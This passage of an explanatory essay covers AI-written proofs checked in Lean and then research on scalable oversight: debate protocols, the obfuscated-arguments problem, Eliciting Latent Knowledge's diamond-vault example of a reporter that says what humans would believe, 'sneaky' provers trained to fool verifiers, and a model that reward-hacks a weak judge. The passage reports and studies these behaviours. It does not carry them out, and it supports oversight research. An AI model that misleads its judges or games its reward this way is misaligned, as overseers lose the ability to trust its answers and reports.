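The same thing can happen to an argument with no mistake in it. If a square table of numbers is symmetric about its diagonal, such as one with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), then multiplying it by itself and adding up the diagonal never gives a negative total. The written proof in Bastounis and colleagues' example first changes coordinates so that only the table's eigenvalues remain, here 3 and −1, and adds their squares to get 10. ChatGPT's Lean version skipped the change of coordinates and added the squares of the four entries, 1 + 4 + 4 + 1, which also makes 10. Both proofs are correct, but the Lean version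 doesn't show whether the written one is.

These mismatches come from the way a model usually produces such code. It revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem. The written argument guides the model, but Lean doesn't check it. If the argument has a gap, the model has to find a way around it in the Lean proof. Lean's acceptance shows that the theorem is true, so the written argument can't have reached a false conclusion, but its reasoning can still be wrong.

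In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, one mismatch concerns how smooth a function has to be. A step in the written proof undoes a kind of differentiation and then limits the size of the result. To control the first m derivatives of the result, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the function it started from, while the Lean code uses m + 5. Both arguments split the function into waves whose frequencies k are pairs of whole numbers. Undoing the differentiation can multiply a wave by roughly |k|, which costs one derivative. The rest are there to make the sum over all waves finite. In two dimensions the number of frequencies of a given size grows in proportion to that size, so terms of size 1/|k|³ add up roughly like

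$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\frac1{16}+\cdots$$

which is finite, whereas terms of size 1/|k|² would add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯, which is not. Three derivatives are therefore enough for the sum, and the paper uses three. The Lean code uses four.

The other mismatch is larger. To show that two solutions of the equations are the same, the proof needs a bound on a term involving the pressure. The bound in the paper depends only on the size of the difference between the two flows. The bound in the Lean code also depends on how sharply that difference varies in space, and neither bound implies the other. The paper uses a standard theorem from the literature at this step, and the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact instead.

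Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. The first mismatch looks harmless, because the functions have derivatives of every order and the Lean proof reaches the theorem with the weaker estimate. But another mathematician who used the four-derivative estimate for a different problem would be relying on a result that Lean never checked. The danger is greater for people who want to learn the method, since they will study the paper.

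An AI system could translate the Lean proof back into English, but somebody would then have to check that the translation was faithful, which is the same difficulty in the other direction. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than Turing's problem of deciding whether a program will stop. This result concerns the worst case over all possible texts, so it doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to translate. Their examples give some reason for hope. When they pointed GPT-6 Astra at the suspect lemma and asked about discrepancies, it found the missing derivative in under four minutes. They report that checking this by hand was slow and delicate, but much easier than searching the whole proof without guidance would have been.

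An author could have each lemma in a paper stated in Lean exactly as written and compare the two versions, as the communities did with the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. That would leave only the reasoning between lemmas to check by eye.

### Two proofs that people could examine

The Jacobian counterexample did not have this problem. The map takes up three lines, and a person can confirm it by hand. The formulas Tao set out to explain that same month were the ones everyone had checked, so no mismatch could arise. People can also experiment with a short answer, for instance by changing a coefficient to see what goes wrong. Van den Essen knew at once that his derivation was right because it ended at the same map. Readers of the 265 pages on the Riemann hypothesis have no test this simple.

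Experts had to assess OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory even though a computer had checked it. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the proof, released on 26 October, shows that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another prize problem, and the other half, about the "mass gap", was still open in late November. The theorem's statement has to define a quantum field theory, and Lean can't check whether the definition captures what physicists mean.

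A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on. Proof checkers such as Lean cannot detect missing credit, because they do not record who had an idea.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The draft has the opposite problem from a computer-checked AI proof, because Masullo can presumably explain his argument but nobody yet knows whether it is right.

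### What is lost when proof comes before understanding

Philosophers had this argument in the 1970s over the four-colour theorem. Tymoczko compared Appel and Haken's computer proof to an experiment and complained mainly that it wasn't **surveyable**, meaning that no mathematician could read it through and be convinced. He thought that earlier proofs had been both surveyable and possible to write out formally, whereas this one could be written out formally but not surveyed.

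In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof of the four color theorem, which cut the number of special cases from 1,834 to 633 but still requires a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, which a proof checker verified in full. Hardly any doubt about the theorem remains, but fifty years after the first proof, nobody has one that a person can read through and check.

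The Riemann proof has become shorter much faster than Appel and Haken's did, but it was less well understood at first. Appel and Haken had devised their strategy themselves and left only the casework to the machine, whereas Alpöge has not yet mastered parts of his own proof's strategy.

In September 2026, before the Riemann proof appeared, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They also said that the companies' race to solve famous problems is harming the field. Klowden and Tao likewise want people to remain at the centre of how mathematicians use AI. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require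 new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. When only people could solve such problems, the solver had to understand the new mathematics first, but a machine-made proof may contain it without anyone having learned it.

It is unclear whether this one does. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, draws on many ideas that people had already toyed with. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports his first impression that the new proof works completely differently.

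Knowing that a theorem is true is useful even if nobody understands its proof. Mathematicians have proved many results on the condition that the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, and Alpöge's code covers the version that many of those results need. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller found a simple way to tell whether a number n is prime. A later, sharper form of his test runs a quick calculation for each whole number up to 2(ln n)², or about 106,000 calculations for a 100-digit number. The guarantee that the test never gives a wrong answer used to depend on the generalised hypothesis, and now holds unconditionally. But most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so for many of them confirmation was the less important part of what they hoped to get from a proof.

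Techno-Science suggests that AI could help mathematicians discover, simplify and explain proofs. Claude has already done the simplifying, and Rubinstein's account shows that a specialist working with AI can reduce millions of lines to a 15-step outline within days. Human proofs can also take years to absorb. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians did not publish full accounts of it until 2006. They could question Perelman, who understood his own argument, whereas Rubinstein has to check Claude's answers, because a fluent explanation may be as unlike the certified proof as the ones that Bastounis and colleagues found.

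Haste could also make these proofs harder to explain. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome AI-written formal proofs but warn that a rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. Alpöge's original code may be an example of what they fear. It is seven times the size of Mathlib, and only one of its 175,187 files contains any comments.

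The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A better sign that people have understood the proof would be a number theorist using its central idea on a different problem without a model's help. The closest example so far is Axiom Math's extension to other zeta functions, which came nine days after the original. It shows that the method works in new cases, but it doesn't show that a person could have extended it without a model's help.

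## Judging claims that cannot be formalised

The proof assistant Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but not whether a patient should have an operation or whether a new tax will reduce smoking. Nobody can derive "this patient will be better off" from axioms. Waiting for the outcome only partly helps, because a patient can do badly after good advice, and nobody sees what would have happened under the other plan.

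People can still break a claim into steps when it cannot be formalised, though some steps call for judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who asks an AI system whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The system searches the literature, throws out studies with clear methodological flaws, keeps the randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and runs the statistics. A program can check the statistics, but only a person can judge whether a flaw is "clear", and human judgement is slow and expensive. For example, a misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, but no company could afford to have lawyers read every line of every contract that a system drafts during training.

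### Two systems and one small disagreement

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes letting a second system do most of the reading. Two systems, Alice and Bob, answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system said the most useful true things, and that system wins while the other loses. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person now has to judge one small fact about passports instead of comparing everything Alaska and Bali offer.

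The method is easiest to follow with a question that has an exact answer. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes among the numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one of them must be false. Bob picks a false count, and Alice has to split that half the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
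|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For numbers up to about a billion, thirty splits are enough, so the judge does thirty additions and tests one number. If Alice gives the true count at the start and keeps telling the truth, Bob has no false claim to point to.

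Irving and his colleagues worked out how far this can go when the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. With no debate, H can answer the questions it can compute alone. If Alice may supply one statement x, H can also confirm claims with a short certificate. If Bob may reply with y, Alice wins exactly when

$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1$$

which means that she has a statement about the question q that survives every reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". With polynomially many turns, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the same class that a single prover can reach in an interactive proof. The mathematics is much simpler here, though. To show that White can force a win in chess, Alice plays White, Bob plays Black, and the judge needs to know only the rules.

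The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never errs. For real debates, Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they call an empirical claim. Their first test used images of handwritten digits and a judge program that saw only a few pixels. With six pixels, the judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits correctly, and 88.9 percent when two debating programs chose which pixels to reveal. The debaters could reveal misleading pixels but could not forge them, which gave the honest debater a large advantage that a debate in words doesn't offer.

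### When nobody can find the flaw

Refuting a lie can be much harder than telling one. In experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and others found arguments that were clearly wrong, but the honest side couldn't locate the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the **obfuscated arguments problem** in 2020 and gave an example based on factoring.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are given a 300-digit number N that is the product of two large primes. Both know from a quick test that N is not prime, but Alice claims that it is. She argues that if N had a factor, one would lie between 2 and the square root of N. She divides this range into ten intervals and asserts that each contains no factor. Nine of these assertions are true. Bob knows that one is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor N, and nobody has published a way to do that on an ordinary computer in a reasonable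 time. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right, and Alice then divides the interval he chose into ten more. His chance of guessing right all the way down to the factor is about one in 10¹⁵⁰.

The judge has no good way to handle this. A rule that Alice wins unless Bob finds the flaw rewards her false argument, but letting Bob win by saying "there's a mistake in there somewhere" would let him beat true arguments too. A 200-page case for a new drug policy gives a dishonest author many places to hide such a flaw, and an honest author may include one by accident.

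The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoids the problem by having Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the person judges only that step, even if the argument has 10,000. Alice and Bob each do only slightly more work than the argument takes, and the honest one wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

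Human judges disagree with each other, so a second version has Alice state probabilities. In the caffeine review, she might say that 75 percent of raters would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob disputes this, the organisers put the question to raters and see whether the share is close to 75 percent. The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the review. It does grow with K², where K says how strongly the final answer can depend on small shifts in people's judgements. "Doesn't grow" is not the same as "small", however. The protocol as printed takes

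$$192\times(150K)^2\times\ln 100$$

samples of the disputed judgement, which is about 20 million for K = 1. A more careful analysis could presumably bring this down a great deal, but no one should read the theorem as a plan for a panel of twelve.

A greater limitation is that the full argument has to exist in a form people could follow. A system that wrote a large program would have to document every part thoroughly enough to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. There may be no such argument for medical advice that a system derived from thousands of weak correlations.

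### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that are expanded only where someone disputes them, but Bob now gives a probability for each of Alice's assertions instead of having to find the flaw. Alice picks one assertion and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that assertion. Her reward is proportional to the size of Bob's error, but she gets it only if she was right about the direction of the error.

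Suppose Alice makes ten assertions, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that each is 90 percent likely to be true and that exactly one is false, so her conclusion, which needs all ten, can't be right. Alice now has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. She will probably pick a true assertion, on which Bob's 90 percent is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by at most 0.01. Alice gains almost nothing, and Bob wins without finding the false assertion.

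However, Alice can lose even with a true argument, because Bob may doubt everything. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each assertion has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority vanished, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 percent chance of changing. For a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 1,000, so a 1 percent chance of error in each step puts no useful limit on the chance that the conclusion changes.

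It seems right to distrust a policy forecast that collapses if one of its 1,000 guesses is slightly off. Mathematical proofs are just as fragile, but Lean can check them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that an unstable argument reduces usefulness but not safety, because Bob can still beat a false one.

The computation is a more serious problem. Bob's work grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of assertions per round, so two assertions multiply it by 64 and ten multiply it by about a billion. It also grows as the reward he has to police gets smaller, and the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice is only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ after d levels of argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096. The July 2026 revision of the paper also corrects a mistake in the original main theorem, which came from the way the first version defined stability. Three authors who joined later found and fixed it. The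 correction is reassuring about the current theorem, but the original mistake shows that even experts can overlook flaws in an argument like this.

### Human judgement as an oracle

In computer science, an **oracle** is a source that answers questions without revealing how it works. In these protocols the oracle is a person. Nayebi correctly objects that the proof of IP = PSPACE fails when the rule is available only by asking someone, a point Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had already made in 2023. The debate theorem still holds because its judge asks the person only about real cases, such as the number 15, whereas sum-check would ask about a mushroom whose "ring" is 2.

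*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that this doesn't always make a second debater necessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi want to avoid debate because it needs two equally capable systems, one of which tells the truth. However, they cite a proof that no single-prover method works for every computation that uses an oracle. For example, if a conclusion depends on whether an odd number of 1,000 experts said yes, one falsified answer reverses it, so the verifier has to ask all 1,000 again.

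But if the conclusion would survive 5 percent wrong answers, the prover has to falsify more than 5 percent to change it. A verifier who rechecks 60 of the answers at random will then catch at least one falsified answer with a probability of 95 percent. The formula is the same as for testing a finished rule on mushrooms, but here the verifier checks experts' answers. Chen and colleagues still need complex techniques to ensure that the prover asked the experts the right questions, especially when later questions depend on earlier answers. Their requirement that the conclusion survive some wrong answers resembles stability in the prover-estimator protocol. Neither method handles conclusions that depend on a single human opinion, which seems reasonable because human opinions are often wrong.

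### What agreement costs

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, complains that debate relies on a correct and unbiased judge, and studies a setting without one. In his model, N agents, some human and some artificial, discuss M objectives, such as honesty, privacy or the safety of a treatment. For each objective there are D possible states of the world and a function that scores each state between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which states are likely. They exchange messages until, for every objective j and every pair of agents i and k,

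$$\Pr\bigl(\,|E_i[f_j]-E_k[f_j]|\le\varepsilon\,\bigr)>1-\delta$$

where E_i[f_j] is the score that agent i expects on objective j. In words, they almost certainly end up with nearly the same estimates.

Nayebi proves that in the worst case any method needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits of communication. Roughly speaking, every pair of agents has to settle every objective, and stating a number to within ε takes log(1/ε) bits. Doubling the objectives doubles the cost, and doubling the agents quadruples it. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should agree on a short list.

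The formula gives a prohibitive number only when there are exponentially many objectives. For one person and one machine with 1,000 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, it gives about 27,000 bits, or 3.4 kilobytes, if we ignore the constant.

The number of states is a more serious matter. Nayebi's general method for reaching agreement takes at most on the order of

$$M N^2 D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

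messages, and for a natural family of methods he proves that a cost in proportion to D is unavoidable. The agents begin with different beliefs, and these can differ about each state separately. If thirty yes-or-no facts describe a patient, D is about a billion, and the first term alone is over four billion messages for one doctor, one machine and one objective.

All this assumes agents can compute anything instantly. Agents with limited computing power have to estimate each other's expectations by sampling, so the time bound becomes exponential in D. Even without the differing beliefs, and with a tolerance of one half, his bound for two agents and one objective is a number with about 19 trillion digits. That figure applies to one procedure and doesn't prove that people need that long, since doctors and patients do reach agreements in practice.

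Nayebi's result about rare events applies better in practice. If two agents differ only about a disaster that has a one-in-a-billion chance, it takes about a billion samples to reveal the difference. He infers that oversight should concentrate on the cases where mistakes are most dangerous. A debater could make the sampling unnecessary by naming the dangerous case, but only if the debater has found it and wants to mention it.

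### The diamond in the vault

A system might know about the dangerous case but fail to report it, simply because of how its developers trained it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It controls the locks and other machinery, and has learned to predict in detail what will happen after any sequence of actions. The owner watches through a camera and approves plans if the diamond still seems to be there afterwards.

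The system evaluates a plan that would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The owner would see what looks like the diamond and approve the plan. The system's predictions may well depend on an internal record that the diamond is gone. In that sense the system knows, and the owner would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

The developers train a reporter, an added part that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on scenes where people are confident of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training, one that translates what the system knows and one that works out what a person watching the camera would believe and says that.

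| What happens | What the camera shows | Training label | Reporter that translates | Reporter that imitates a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | "yes" | "yes" | "yes" |
| Thief takes the diamond | Empty stand | "no" | "no" | "no" |
| Thief leaves a picture | Diamond | none, or "yes" by mistake | "no" | "yes" |

If the training scenes include only the first two rows, both reporters fit the labels equally well, and the learner's inductive bias determines which one training produces. If people also labelled some scenes from the third row and were fooled by the picture, training selects the wrong reporter, the imitator, because it fits the labels better. With 1,000 scenes, ten of which fooled the labellers, the translator agrees with 990 labels and the imitator with all 1,000. More training on labels like these makes the problem worse.

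One remedy is to add training examples in which the truth differs from what a person would believe. The owner could stage thefts in which a picture of the diamond fools the camera, and label them correctly. That teaches the reporter about pictures, but a cleverer system may find a form of tampering that no person has thought of, and nobody can label an example they can't recognise. Developers also can't count on training to favour translation as the simpler rule. The system may represent the world in terms quite unlike "diamond" and "vault", which could make translation complicated, and it may already have a model of what people believe. The 2021 report describes a way in which each of a series of such remedies could fail. These are worst cases, and a real system might be easier to read.

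Debate could help here, because a rival system would gain by telling the owner to look behind the picture. But it helps only if there is something to look at. Irving and colleagues note that two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) adds that work on debate has mostly focused on how to certify an answer, and has neglected how to ensure that training produces a system that computes the right answers. Even a perfect judge of the first two rows of the table could not rule out either reporter.

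### People and weaker models as judges

Researchers have tested how well weaker judges do, usually on questions whose answers the researchers already knew. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, people answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while human experts who had the story argued with each other and quoted from it. The judges got 84 percent right, against 74 percent under *consultancy*, where they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that many of the mistakes under consultancy arose because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the experts with language models. Human judges got 88 percent right, up from 60 percent without help, and weaker models acting as judges got 76 percent,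 up from 48.

In both studies the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and debate helped partly because the debaters found the right quotation. A doctor who has the patient's whole file and still can't tell whether the plan is good is in a different situation. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave weaker models acting as judges the same material as the debaters in 2024, the gains from debate mostly shrank or disappeared.

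Also in 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the answers themselves easier to check, a property they called legibility. They found that training a model only to get school maths problems right could make its written solutions harder to follow. So they trained a small verifier along with two kinds of prover, a helpful one that had to convince the verifier of correct solutions and a sneaky one that had to convince it of wrong ones. As training went on, people with little time got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky one's. The decline matters as much as the improvement, because teaching a model what convinces a checker also teaches it how to mislead one.

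Results from 2026 say more about when a second system helps. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. One strong model proposed a solution, and in the debates another copy could agree or object. The baseline was fairer than in older studies, since the lone consultant defended its own answer and nobody forced it to argue for a wrong one. Across five pairs of models, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three and did nothing in the other two. (The score averages how well the judge recognises right and wrong solutions.)

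Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the objections. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection as if it were testimony instead of checking it. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so one independent critique gave most of the improvement. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible and easy to test before relying on a critic.

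Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 human judges on obscure topics in science and technology, such as mirror life, and made sure that about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The table compares the human judges with some of the models that judged debates without any planted belief.

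| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

Among people who questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The title slightly overstates the result in favour of humans. Judges chose between two statements, so guessing would score 50 percent, and the percentages imply that only 92 people judged these debates. With so few judges, 57.6 percent is not clearly better than chance. The debates undid false beliefs, which matters, but they didn't turn lay people into reliable judges of mirror life. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3 percent. People who were at least 75 percent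 confident after a debate were right 74 percent of the time, so an overseer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert.

Style also influences human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which tricks such as jargon, padding and fallacies shifted verdicts on detective stories by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether the suspect was guilty or innocent.

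The debaters in these three 2026 studies had not been trained to persuade the judge. Such training rewards whatever persuades, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on competition-style maths problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, accepted its answer. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Before long the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model was learning what the judge would believe, like the second reporter in the vault example.

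In the other arm of the experiment, the same model also played a critic, which gained whatever reward the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy did not decline.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point gain at the peak is modest. Staying at that peak matters more, because someone training a system to give medical or policy advice has no answer key and so can't tell when to stop.

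The critic needed a word limit, though. Without one, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, right or wrong, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by capping critiques at 150 words, but the cap also kept the critic from explaining subtle mistakes properly. They think debate training probably teaches players to fool the judge unless someone restricts them. They could tell when the judge was being fooled because they had the correct answers. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 study of four oversight games, found that debate held up best against a stronger opponent, but oversight succeeded less often in every game as the gap in ability grew.
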